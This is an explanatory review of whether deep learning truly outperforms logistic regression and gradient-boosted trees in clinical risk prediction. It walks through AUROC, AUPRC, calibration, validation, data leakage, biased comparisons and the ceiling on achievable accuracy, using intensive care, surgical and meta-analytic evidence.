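# Deep Learning Versus Simpler Models in Clinical Prediction: The Evidence and the Sources of Exaggerated Accuracy Gaps

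## The models, the data and how accuracy is measured

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's data to estimate the probability that the patient has a condition (diagnosis) or will later have an outcome such as death or a stroke (prognosis). Doctors use these estimates to choose between treatments and decide who needs closer monitoring. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) report that there are more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19, but that hospitals routinely use very few prediction models.

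For decades the usual method for clinical prediction was logistic regression, which combines patient variables into a weighted sum. Newer models often use gradient-boosted trees or deep learning (neural networks with many layers). Many papers report that neural networks predict better than simpler models. The accuracy gap is the deep model's performance minus the simpler model's.

Death in hospital is a convenient running example because intensive care doctors have long used scores to predict it. One such score, SAPS II, was introduced in *A new Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II)* (1993) and adds up points for 17 variables, including age, physiological measurements and the type of admission. More recently, *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues, 2026) used records from the first six hours of each stay to predict death in hospital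 within 30 days for 65,366 intensive care patients at one US hospital. Of the patients held back for testing, 10.6% died.

### From a patient's data to a risk

Logistic regression multiplies each variable $x$ by a weight $b$, adds the products to a constant, and converts the sum $z$ into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1:

$$z = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training means finding the weights under which the deaths and survivals in the data are most probable, often with a penalty on large weights. For example, *Mortality prediction using SAPS II* (Le Gall, Neumann and colleagues, 2005) gives the original formula for converting a SAPS II score $S$ to a risk of hospital death as $z = -7.7631 + 0.0737\,S + 0.9971\,\ln(S+1)$. A patient with 36 points, about the average in the paper's French data, has $z = -1.51$ and a risk of 18%. With 60 points, $z$ is 0.76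 and the risk is 68%. Logistic regression fits a curved relationship, or lets one variable change the effect of another, only where an analyst adds a term for it, as the developers of SAPS II did with the logarithm.

Gradient-boosted trees build $z$ by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. A decision tree sorts patients by yes-or-no splits (over 75 or not, then responsive or not) and assigns a number to each final group. Boosting starts by giving every patient the same $z$, compares the resulting risks with what happened, fits a small tree to the errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to $z$, and repeats, often hundreds of times. For example, a death rate of 10.6% corresponds to a starting $z$ of −2.13. If one tree adds 0.8 for an unresponsive patient over 75 and another subtracts 0.2 for normal oxygen levels (both values are invented), the total is −1.53, which gives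 a risk of 18%. Splits capture thresholds, and splits beneath other splits capture interactions between variables, so an analyst does not have to specify either. XGBoost and LightGBM are the common software versions.

A neural network passes the variables through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative values with zero, and the next layer does the same with the results. The last layer is in effect a logistic regression on the outputs of the layer before it. Training starts with random weights. The training algorithm measures the error on a batch of patients, calculates how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating these steps many thousands of times. Ismukhamedova and colleagues used a network that condenses 1,587 columns into 128 numbers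 before the final step. Because random starting weights lead to slightly different networks, they trained five and averaged the predictions.

Some deep networks, called convolutional networks, slide small filters across an image. Others, called transformers, compute how strongly each element of an input should influence every other. Researchers have also adapted deep networks to tables of patient data. *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction* (John, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared a transformer and a residual network, which has connections that skip layers, with logistic regression and XGBoost. Some networks are also pre-trained, meaning they are first trained on other data.

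### Tables, records over time and images

Tabular data have one row per patient and one column per variable. A health record is instead a list of dated events, longer for some patients than for others, and researchers have to convert it to a table before they can use logistic regression or boosted trees. Ismukhamedova and colleagues summarised each of 317 bedside and laboratory measurements by its mean, minimum, maximum, last value and number of readings, which gave 1,587 columns with age and sex included. John and colleagues reduced a year of diagnoses and prescriptions to yes-or-no columns.

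Flattening discards the order of measurements. Systolic pressures of 120, 80 and 100 yield the same five summaries as 80, 120 and 100, although the first patient's pressure fell and then partly recovered, while the second's rose and then partly fell back. A network that takes the sequence as input could use this difference. But the flattened table also includes count features, which record how often something appears in the record. These carry information because staff measure unstable patients more often. Ismukhamedova and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the 317 counts alone, and it ranked patients about as well as SAPS II.

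An X-ray is a grid of brightness values, but unlike a column in a table, a single pixel has no fixed meaning for a weight to capture, because a small shift in the patient's position moves the edge of the lung to different pixels. Convolutional filters respond to a pattern wherever it appears in the image. Simpler models usually need measurements extracted first, such as the heart rate and intervals that a machine prints from an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity). Comparing a network on the raw image or signal with a regression on such measurements therefore tests both the algorithm and the input at once.

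### Ranking patients: AUROC and AUPRC

Plain accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, is a poor measure when the outcome is uncommon. A model that predicted survival for everybody in the 2026 study would be right 89.4% of the time but would miss every death.

The usual measure of accuracy is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients who died had predicted risks of 0.7 and 0.4, and four who survived had 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives eight pairs. The patient who died had the higher predicted risk in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives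 1.0.

The AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is based on recall, the share of deaths that lie above a given risk threshold, and precision, the share of patients above the threshold who died. A common approximation averages the precision at each death, going down the ranking. In the small case, precision is 1 at the patient scored 0.7 and 2/3 at the patient scored 0.4 (two deaths among the top three), for an average of 0.83. If ten survivors with the same score replace each survivor, deaths become rarer but the model is unchanged. The AUROC stays at 0.875, but precision at the second death drops to 2/12 and the average to 0.58.

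McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put the two measures into matching form:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - P(\text{no outcome})\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score}>t)}\right]$$

Here $t$ runs over the scores of patients with the outcome, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of patients without the outcome who score above $t$. The denominator on the right is small near the top of the ranking, so the AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes among the highest scores, whereas the AUROC weighs all mistakes equally. The choice between them should depend on which mistakes matter in use. McDermott and colleagues proved that the AUPRC is not in general the better measure for rare outcomes, although machine-learning papers often say it is. Van Calster, Collins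 and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, likewise see no grounds for calling the AUROC misleading when outcomes are rare.

The choice of metric changes how large a gap looks. Ismukhamedova and colleagues compared the average of five networks with a logistic regression averaged over five fits. For the same patients and predictions, the difference was 0.013 in AUROC and 0.037 in AUPRC.

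### Calibration

Both measures depend only on the order of the predictions. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would change neither measure, even though a patient's predicted risk of 90% would become 0.9%. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome.

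A model can rank patients well but be poorly calibrated, as SAPS II was in France. When Le Gall and colleagues applied the 1993 formula to French patients from 1998 and 1999, its AUROC was 0.858, but only 84 patients died for every 100 deaths it predicted. Among drug overdose patients, only 21 died per 100 predicted. Re-estimating the formula's three coefficients on French data lowered the predicted risk at 60 points from 68% to 52% and brought observed deaths to within 1% of predicted deaths. The AUROC remained 0.858 because risk rises with points under both formulas, so patients keep the same rank. Calibration remained poor among overdose patients, with 25 deaths per 100 predicted, even though the overall total was nearly correct.

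A calibration slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme (too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones), while a slope above 1 means that they are too close to the average risk. In *Developing and validating an explainable digital mortality prediction tool*, a study of deaths among extremely preterm infants, a neural network and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) both had an AUROC of 0.757, with slopes of 1.08 and 1.26, respectively. Logistic regression had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.746 and a slope of 1.01.

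Errors in predicted risk matter because doctors act on thresholds. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for ovarian tumours with a recommended threshold of 10% for advanced surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated. Net benefit, a measure of the value of decisions, is based on the same trade-off. If the predicted risks are wrong, surgeons are unknowingly applying a different threshold. Yet researchers often leave out calibration. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a 2026 review of 45 studies of sepsis after abdominal surgery, found an explicit calibration analysis in nine.

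### Training, tuning and testing

A flexible model can overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in its training data as well as real ones. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this with data on 20,207 trauma patients by fitting logistic regressions with four real predictors of death and ten variables of random noise. With small samples, the AUROC on the training patients ranged from 0.7 to nearly 1, compared with 0.815 for a model built on all the data.

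Researchers therefore train and test models on different patients. Ismukhamedova and colleagues trained on 45,756 patients and used another 9,804 for tuning, which meant choosing the strength of the regression's penalty and the point at which to stop training the network. Once these choices were fixed, they tested the models on the remaining 9,806. Many papers call the tuning set a "validation set", which can be confused with the final test set. Cross-validation makes fuller use of the data by dividing the patients into, say, ten groups, training on nine and testing on the tenth, then repeating the process until each group has been used for testing. Collins and colleagues prefer cross-validation or repeated resampling to a single random split, but accept that a deep network may take too long to train ten times.

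Both approaches are internal validation, because the test patients come from the same source as the training patients. External validation tests the model on patients from elsewhere. The networks of Ismukhamedova and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.897 internally, and 0.833, 0.774 and 0.727 on three outside databases. Part of that fall reflects missing inputs rather than different patients, because the database with the lowest result had only 18.4% of the inputs. The label "external" is not always accurate. Le Gall and colleagues used it for a test on a random half of the same French data.

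A model's AUROC also depends on the patients it is tested on, so a gap between two models is meaningful only if both were tested on the same patients. SAPS II had an AUROC of 0.86 in its original validation sample and 0.793 in the 2026 study, which had a different mix of patients and a 30-day limit on the outcome. A new network with an AUROC of 0.84 on the 2026 patients would look worse than SAPS II if compared with the original figure, but would beat it by almost 0.05 on the same patients.

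### What a reported gap contains

Even then, the gap in a paper can exceed the one that the algorithm deserves. It helps to write it as a sum:

*reported gap = real gap + weak baseline + data leakage + favourable data set + chance and selection*

The baseline is the simpler model or existing score used for comparison. The terms can overlap, and some can be negative, so the sum is only approximate. An early sign that the extra terms matter came from Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*. They checked 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning for five signs of unfairness, such as unsound validation or different variables for the two models. Comparisons with none of these signs showed an average difference of zero. In the others, machine learning led by an average of 0.34 on a logit scale, which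 would raise an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81. Few of the studies used deep networks, so the review tells us more about how people compare models than about deep learning.

The 2026 study allows a breakdown with a deep model. All four predictors below ranked the same 9,806 patients.

| Predictor | Data used | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA, a score of organ failure | first 24 hours | 0.731 | 0.276 |
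| SAPS II | first 24 hours | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| Logistic regression, 1,587 columns | first 6 hours | 0.884 | 0.546 |
| Five neural networks, averaged, same columns | first 6 hours | 0.897 | 0.581 |

The networks outscore SOFA by 0.166. Logistic regression on the same columns outscores SOFA by 0.153, so most of the networks' lead comes from richer data and a weak baseline. About half of the remaining 0.013 comes from averaging five networks, since a single network scored 0.891 on average. Averaging five regressions brought no gain. A hospital able to run five networks would get the benefit of averaging, but only about 0.006 of the lead comes from the architecture itself.

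Data leakage means that a model receives information in training or testing that would not be available in real use. On one external database, supplying the total length of stay, which is unknown until the stay ends, raised the AUROC for predicting death within 48 hours from 0.784 to 0.942. Such a leak widens the accuracy gap between deep and simpler models when only the deep model receives the extra information, or when the deep model uses it better.

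The choice of data set can move the gap in either direction. When the networks and the regression were applied unchanged to the outside databases, the networks led by 0.039 on one and trailed by 0.011 on another in predicting death within seven days. A paper based only on the first database would show a clear advantage for the networks. Chance also affects the gap. In the one-to-one comparison for death within 48 hours, its 95% interval ran from −0.003 to 0.012. A research team that tries several networks, outcomes and data sets and publishes the best result will tend to pick cases in which chance favoured the network.

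## Head-to-head results on tables of patient variables

The 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues found no average advantage for machine learning in fair comparisons, but it covers mostly small studies. Its 71 papers, published between January 2016 and August 2017, each fitted both a logistic regression and a machine-learning model to patient data. The median study had 1,250 patients, 19 candidate variables and 8 events per variable, where an event is a patient in the rarer of the two outcome groups. The review excludes predictions from single images or signals, as well as data with very large numbers of variables.

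Christodoulou and colleagues averaged the differences on the logit scale, where an AUROC of $A$ becomes $\ln\frac{A}{1-A}$, because the AUROC cannot exceed 1 and differences become smaller near that limit. The average difference was zero (95% interval −0.18 to 0.18) in the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, while the other 137 showed an average lead of 0.34 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.47). A shift of 0.34 on this scale raises an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81, but raises one of 0.90 only to 0.93.

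The interval around the estimate of zero difference is wide. If logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.75, the interval is compatible with an average for machine learning from 0.71 to 0.78. That rules out a large average advantage but not an advantage of 0.03, and some of the largest later studies have found gaps of about that size.

A comparison counted as high-risk if the answer to any of the five questions about fairness was "yes" or "unclear", so the label covers poor reporting as well as real unfairness. The most common problem was validation, which was unsound or unclear for at least one model in 48 of the 71 studies, often because researchers had chosen variables or settings using all the patients, including those meant for testing. High-risk comparisons may also differ from the rest in other ways. For example, a team that validates carefully may also fit a better regression.

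The regressions in these papers were not especially good. Only 7 of the 71 studies checked for curved relationships when fitting the logistic regression, and 20 cut some or all continuous variables, such as age, into categories, which discards information. Most of the neural networks were shallow. Of the 26 studies that used them, 22 had a single hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output) and 3 had more than one. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, a 2025 commentary, points out that the finding of no benefit applies only to the AUROC, because 56 of the studies did not report calibration and only one examined clinical usefulness.

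### Modern networks on eleven health databases

John and colleagues ran the comparison with newer networks and far more patients. They predicted dementia within five years in people aged 55 to 84, lung cancer within three years in people aged 45 to 65, and bipolar disorder within one year in patients diagnosed with major depression. The data came from insurance claims and health records in North America, Europe and Asia. They trained the dementia and lung cancer models on six databases and the bipolar disorder models on four, because the other two had fewer than five bipolar cases each. They tested the models on all eleven databases in the study.

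The training cohorts varied widely in size. For dementia, the smallest cohort, from a Korean hospital, had 54,723 people and 587 cases, while the largest, from US health records, had 7.8 million people and 306,923 cases. Lung cancer was much rarer, with 41 cases in the Korean data and 21 at a New York medical centre.

In each test, John and colleagues ranked logistic regression, XGBoost, the residual network (ResNet) and the transformer by AUROC. They then applied Friedman's test, which checks whether the models' average ranks differ more than expected by chance. A larger test statistic $Q$ means more consistent differences in rank.

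| Tests included | $Q$ | p-value | Ranking by AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, internal and external | 38.4 | <0.0001 | Logistic regression and XGBoost ahead of both networks |
| Internal only | 6.2 | 0.10 | No significant difference |
| External only | 34.6 | <0.0001 | Logistic regression and XGBoost ahead of both networks |
| Models from the four smaller databases | 40.6 | <0.0001 | Logistic regression and XGBoost ahead of both networks |
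| The two largest databases | 1.7 | 0.63 | No significant difference |

Logistic regression and XGBoost did not differ significantly from each other, and neither did the two networks. However, ranks do not show the size of a lead. A network that loses by 0.001 every time gets the same average rank as one that loses by 0.1.

John and colleagues conclude from the contrast between internal and external tests that deep models generalize less well to new databases. The transformer trained on the Korean lung cancer data is at least one clear case. Its internal AUROC was 0.85 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.91), but its performance dropped on other databases. Part of the overall contrast could still be due to the larger number of external rankings, since a difference of the same size is easier to detect with more rankings. The 16 training cohorts allow at most 16 internal rankings, whereas each trained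 model could have up to ten external tests. The external rankings are also not independent, because the same model appears in many of them, so their p-value overstates the certainty.

Learning curves help explain why the networks fell behind. John and colleagues trained each type of model on larger and larger portions of a training set and plotted its AUROC against the number of patients with the outcome. Logistic regression and XGBoost levelled off with fewer cases than the networks did. In the largest dementia cohorts, all four methods reached similar AUROCs, with ResNet slightly behind. For lung cancer and bipolar disorder, the curves were still rising when the data ran out. Even the largest lung cancer cohort, with almost 6 million people, had only 5,937 cases.

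The curves may slightly understate how well the networks perform with less training data. Because training took so long, John and colleagues tuned each model on the full training set and reused those settings for the smaller portions, where other settings might have worked better. They say this may explain some of ResNet's erratic results. The convergence at the upper end of the curves does not depend on this shortcut.

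The transformer was about as well calibrated as the simpler models, and only ResNet was clearly worse. The measure was the average absolute difference between predicted and observed risk, which is easy to keep small when an outcome is rare. If 0.1% of people develop lung cancer, a model that gives everybody a risk of 0.1% has an error close to zero but is useless for finding patients. John and colleagues found excellent calibration in many models that ranked patients poorly. Among models with an AUROC of at least 0.70, calibration did not differ significantly between the four methods.

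### Surgical registries

Surgical registries are good for comparing models because trained staff record the same variables for every patient. *Simple models match complex AI in surgery risk* (Yesil, 2026) describes a benchmark released as a medRxiv preprint in September 2026. The researchers trained models on 4,995,670 operations from 2018 to 2022 and tested them on 963,565 from 2024. All the models used the same 69 clinician-reviewed preoperative variables to predict four outcomes within 30 days of surgery.

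The FT-Transformer, a deep model that treats each column of a table as an element of a sequence, had the highest AUROC for all four outcomes (0.755 to 0.955). Logistic regression scored 0.010 to 0.030 lower. A plain neural network was statistically indistinguishable from the transformer. Classifiers that used a language model to turn each patient's data into a list of numbers did no better than models trained directly on the table. No single method led on both AUROC and AUPRC.

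Deep learning's advantage here is real. All the models used the same inputs and were tested on later patients, and a lead on all four outcomes with almost a million test cases is unlikely to be chance. A gap of 0.030 means the transformer correctly orders three more of every hundred pairs of patients. Near the top of the scale, a smaller gap can matter as much. If logistic regression were 0.010 behind on the outcome where the transformer reached 0.955, it would misorder 5.5% of pairs, about a fifth more than the transformer's 4.5%.

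Yesil argues that such narrow margins leave hospitals with no financial or operational reason to run transformers. The figures are not enough to support that conclusion, because an AUROC gap does not show how many treatment decisions would change, and Yesil reports neither calibration nor net benefit. Yesil also gives no separate result for gradient-boosted trees, so the transformers' AUROC lead of 0.010 to 0.030 is over logistic regression, not necessarily over the best simpler model.

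A French study of 165,640 cardiac surgery patients from 43 centres compared a transformer with gradient boosting and logistic regression in predicting death in hospital. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of prediction models in cardiac surgery, lists an AUROC of 0.834 (0.831 to 0.838) for the transformer. Fukuyo, Tokunaga and colleagues (2025), in *Which Method Best Predicts Postoperative Complications*, report 0.823 for gradient boosting and 0.804 for logistic regression. The transformer led logistic regression by 0.030 but gradient boosting by only 0.011. The study had no external validation.

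Other registries contain little predictive information for any flexible model to use. In *Practical Limits of Preoperative Registry-based Risk Prediction After Bariatric Surgery*, Monshizadeh, Rezvani and colleagues (2026) found no consistent advantage for XGBoost over logistic regression in 702,614 patients who had weight-loss surgery in the United States. They trained the models on operations from 2020 to 2022 and tested them on those from 2023, using 30 preoperative variables. XGBoost's AUROC was typically between 0.58 and 0.62. If one patient who had the outcome is paired with one who did not, an AUROC in this range means that the model ranked the wrong patient as higher risk in about four pairs in ten.

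The set-up, if anything, favoured XGBoost. Monshizadeh and colleagues gave their machine-learning models extra columns showing which laboratory results were missing, and these columns contributed to the predictions. They fitted the logistic regression without a penalty on large weights. For readmission after sleeve gastrectomy, the most common operation, the calibration slopes were 0.98 for XGBoost and 1.02 for logistic regression, both close to the ideal of 1. Both models had limited net benefit at best. For leaks from the surgical join or staple line, which affected 0.2% of patients, both models were poorly calibrated and had no meaningful net benefit.

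Monshizadeh and colleagues did not test a deep network, so their study does not rule out that one would have done better. They found that a method that can detect curved relationships and interactions on its own had no consistent advantage with these 30 variables.

Results from outside surgery also suggest that neural networks have become competitive with trees on tables. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compares 23 models on 94 public biomedical tables. Pre-trained models performed best as a group, but boosted trees and carefully tuned plain networks were close behind and often did better when computing time was limited. The tables range from health records to genomics and drug discovery, so the overall ranking is only a rough guide to how the models would perform on a hospital's own patients.

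### Meta-analyses of single diseases

Meta-analyses that pool published studies of one disease often report bigger gaps than the registries do. *Comparison of machine learning models with conventional statistical methods*, a 2025 meta-analysis, covers 59 studies of patients who had a narrowed heart artery opened with a catheter. Machine learning had the higher pooled AUROC for every outcome:

| Outcome after the procedure | Machine learning | Logistic regression or risk score | p-value |
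|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Death over a longer period | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| Bleeding | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Major cardiac events | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

None of the five differences is statistically significant, and the meta-analysis concludes that the two approaches perform comparably. That conclusion is too strong to draw from the p-values. The same approach led in all five comparisons, which is hard to dismiss as noise, and some of the comparisons rest on as few as four studies. The meta-analysis also pooled the results for each kind of model separately and then compared the pooled values, although both kinds came from the same studies. Pooling the differences within each study would have removed much of the variation between studies and made the test more sensitive.

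These results are also hard to trust. Depending on the outcome, between 69% and 93% of the studies had a high risk of bias. The meta-analysis took the best machine-learning model from each study, which favours whichever type of model was tried more often, and its comparison models included older risk scores as well as newly fitted regressions. Giving both types of model similar variables had an inconsistent effect. For longer-term death, the lead was smaller with similar variables than with different ones (0.03 versus 0.06), but for death within a year it was slightly larger (0.06 versus 0.05).

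Another cardiology meta-analysis was more favorable to logistic regression. *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Major Cardiovascular Events* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 59,392 heart attack patients. In validation data, the pooled C-index (equivalent to the AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome) was 0.80 for logistic regression and 0.77 for all models together, including logistic regression. Random forests had the highest C-index in training data, 0.87, but it fell by 0.10 in validation, a typical sign of overfitting. Xiang and colleagues also state that machine learning improved on traditional scores by 12 to 15%, which is hard to reconcile with the C-index of 0.78 they give for one of those scores, GRACE.

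The difference between 0.80 and 0.77 is not an accuracy gap in the sense used here, because the models came from different studies and therefore from different patients. The same problem affects two smaller reviews that reached opposite results:

- *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* (2026) gives pooled AUROCs of 0.846 for machine learning and 0.775 for regression in predicting leaks after stomach cancer surgery (p = 0.09). Only two machine-learning studies contributed to this result.
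- *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025) concerns stroke patients who do badly even though doctors reopen the blocked artery. Regression models had a mean AUROC of 0.83, with a range of 0.78 to 0.87. Machine-learning models had a mean of 0.81 and a range of 0.65 to 0.98.

Such a wide range is expected when flexible models are trained on few patients, and the stroke review suggests small samples and overfitting as likely causes. Regardless of their average results, these reviews are much weaker evidence about algorithms than a single registry in which every model ranks the same patients.

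### Whether sample size explains the disagreement

There is good evidence that deep learning needs a lot of data, which could explain the conflicting results if it also outperforms simpler models once it has enough. The 2025 meta-analysis of heart procedures cites research indicating that neural networks and other flexible methods may need at least ten times as many events per variable as logistic regression, and it mentions a threshold of 200. The median study in the 2019 review had 8. In the learning curves of John and colleagues, the networks catch up within single databases as the number of cases grows.

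If size were the whole explanation, deep learning should win consistently in large studies and lose in small ones. The surgical studies collected by Fukuyo and colleagues do not follow that pattern. These are the ones with more than 100,000 patients that give an AUROC for both deep learning and logistic regression:

| Outcome and type of surgery | Patients | Deep learning | Gradient boosting | Logistic regression |
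|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wound infection, any surgery | 2,882,526 | 0.852 | not given | 0.816 |
| Death, non-cardiac surgery | 454,404 | 0.926 | 0.942 | 0.937 |
| Deep vein thrombosis, weight-loss surgery | 436,807 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Wound infection, colorectal cancer surgery | 275,152 | 0.769 | 0.766 | 0.677 |
| Kidney injury, non-cardiac surgery | 239,267 | 0.832 | 0.836 | 0.825 |
| Death, cardiac surgery | 165,640 | 0.834 | 0.823 | 0.804 |
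| Gastrointestinal bleeding, weight-loss surgery | 159,959 | 0.741 | 0.746 | 0.709 |
| Pneumonia, any surgery | 111,888 | 0.84 | 0.861 | 0.852 |

Deep learning beat logistic regression in six of the eight studies, with a median gap of 0.02. But it beat gradient boosting in only two of the seven studies that tested both, and by no more than 0.011. Study size does not predict the result. Deep learning came last of the three methods in a study of 454,404 patients and first in one of 165,640.

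The biggest gaps are in the smallest studies. In the same review, four studies with fewer than 5,000 patients reported results for both methods, and deep learning outperformed logistic regression in all four, by 0.02, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.40. The gap of 0.40 comes from a study of 549 children who had heart surgery, where the network had an AUROC of 0.95 and the regression had 0.55, barely better than chance. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the learning curves. Fukuyo and colleagues suspect publication bias, since a small study in which the new method does worse is less likely to be published.

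The number of patients can also overstate how much information a model has to learn from. The weight-loss registry of Monshizadeh and colleagues includes 702,614 patients but only 206 deaths and 1,386 leaks. With 30 variables, that is about 7 deaths per variable, slightly fewer than in the median study of the 2019 review. By this measure, one of the largest data sets in the field is small for predicting death, although its 22,428 readmissions were enough to give a model a fair chance of finding any strong pattern.

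Deep learning does not always outperform simpler models, even when the training data include many events. John and colleagues used three quarters of each cohort for training, so their largest dementia models learned from about 5.9 million people and 230,000 cases. The 2026 surgical benchmark had 5.0 million operations. Both studies used a transformer adapted to tables, but it only matched the simpler models on the dementia data, while it outperformed logistic regression on every surgical outcome. Since both datasets were this large, the difference more likely comes from the variables. Apart from age and a comorbidity score, the dementia models had only yes-or-no variables, which cannot individually have a curved relationship with the outcome for a network to learn.

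## Why simple models are hard to beat on patient tables

The variables in a table limit how well any model can rank patients. Two patients with the same value in every column can have different outcomes, and no model can distinguish them using the table alone. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) use the term aleatoric uncertainty for the uncertainty that remains even with the best possible model.

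### The ceiling on AUROC

Suppose a model knows each patient's exact risk $r$, meaning the share of patients with the same recorded values who have the outcome. Suppose also that these risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that half of all patients have the outcome. High risks are then more common among patients with the outcome, where the density of $r$ is $2r$, and low risks among the rest, where it is $2(1-r)$. The AUROC is the probability that a patient with the outcome has the higher risk of the two:

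$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 2r\left[\int_0^r 2(1-s)\,ds\right]dr = \int_0^1 2r\,(2r-r^2)\,dr = \frac{4}{3}-\frac{1}{2} = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

The inner integral is the share of patients without the outcome whose risk is below $r$. Win Vector's *0.83 is a Special AUC* (2020) gives the same derivation. No other ranking can do better on average, because any change would place some lower-risk patients above higher-risk ones.

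The ceiling depends on how widely the risks are spread. In a simulation, van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, gave 100,000 people known risks, drew their outcomes at random from those risks, and calculated the AUROC of the true risks:

| Spread of true risks | AUROC of a perfect model |
|---|---|
| Mostly near 0 or 1 | 0.93 |
| Even, from 0 to 1 | 0.83 |
| Even, from 0 to 0.5 | 0.72 |
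| Bell-shaped, from 0 to 1 | 0.67 |
| Bell-shaped, from 0 to 0.5 | 0.61 |

A ceiling on AUROC limits how far one model can outperform another. If the ceiling is 0.83 and logistic regression reaches 0.80, no network can beat it by more than 0.03. The ceiling for a real table is unknown because nobody can observe patients' true risks. When very different methods level off at the same AUROC, as they did in the largest dementia cohorts, they may have reached the ceiling, but they could also all be missing the same pattern.

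The AUROC ceiling applies to a particular set of variables, not to a disease. According to van Dalen, a tool that exceeds 0.67 when risks are bell-shaped must be increasingly inaccurate, but this is true only if the variables stay the same. Suppose 100 patients are each given a risk of 25%. A new blood test might divide them into 50 with a risk of 45% and 50 with a risk of 5%. Both sets of estimates are well calibrated, but the second ranks patients better. Adding information can therefore raise the AUROC even when changing the algorithm cannot.

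Models with the same AUROC can give the same patient different risk estimates. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models of ovarian cancer risk, varying the algorithm, the coding of variables, the measurement definitions and the hospital that supplied the training data. The average AUROC on 100 test patients was 0.92 to 0.93. Yet even with 10,000 training patients per model, the middle 95% of the risk estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average. With a 10% risk threshold for surgery, 11% of models would lead to a different decision from the majority for a typical patient.

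### Risk factors that add up

Logistic regression without interaction terms assumes that each variable shifts $z$ by an amount that does not depend on the other variables. The model can still represent a factor that raises risk much more in sicker patients, because $z$ is the logarithm of the odds. A factor that adds 0.7 to $z$ doubles the odds, which raises a healthier patient's risk from 2% to 4% and a sicker patient's risk from 20% to 33%.

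Many clinical variables come close to this pattern once an analyst has coded them sensibly. Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, examined 217,216 patients admitted with a heart attack or unstable angina and found roughly straight-line relationships between ten predictors and the log-odds of death in hospital. In 54,081 patients with heart failure, the relationships were curved, so the logistic regression used splines, which are smooth curves built from a few joined pieces. It had 44 weights, with four for each of nine continuous variables and one for each of eight yes-or-no variables. The splines left fewer curved relationships that only a more flexible model could fit.

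Interactions matter less for ranking than one might expect. Each invented example below has four equally large groups of patients. In the first, a drug is dangerous only for patients with kidney disease. In the second, a drug protects patients with a condition but harms those without it.

| | Neither | Disease only | Drug only | Both | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous combination, true risk | 5% | 5% | 5% | 30% | 0.73 |
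| Additive regression | 2% | 8% | 8% | 27% | 0.73 |
| Reversed effect, true risk | 10% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 0.66 |
| Additive regression | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |

In the first example, the regression gets every risk wrong but loses no AUROC, because it still ranks patients with the dangerous combination highest and only misorders patients whose true risks are equal. In the second, it cannot distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk patients, because neither factor alone changes the average risk. A tree that splits on one factor and then the other can represent both patterns. With more variables, the first kind of interaction also lowers the regression's AUROC, because a patient whose risk it overestimates at 8% can rank above patients whose true risk is 6%.

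Similarly, a sudden jump in risk above some blood level barely distorts the ranking of patients as long as risk never falls as the level rises. A U-shaped relationship distorts it more. Heart rate is an example, because very slow and very fast rates are both dangerous. An analyst can model a curve with a spline, but a table with 30 variables has 435 possible pairwise interactions, and few analysts check them all. Boosted trees improve most on simpler models when such interactions are strong and nobody has specified them.

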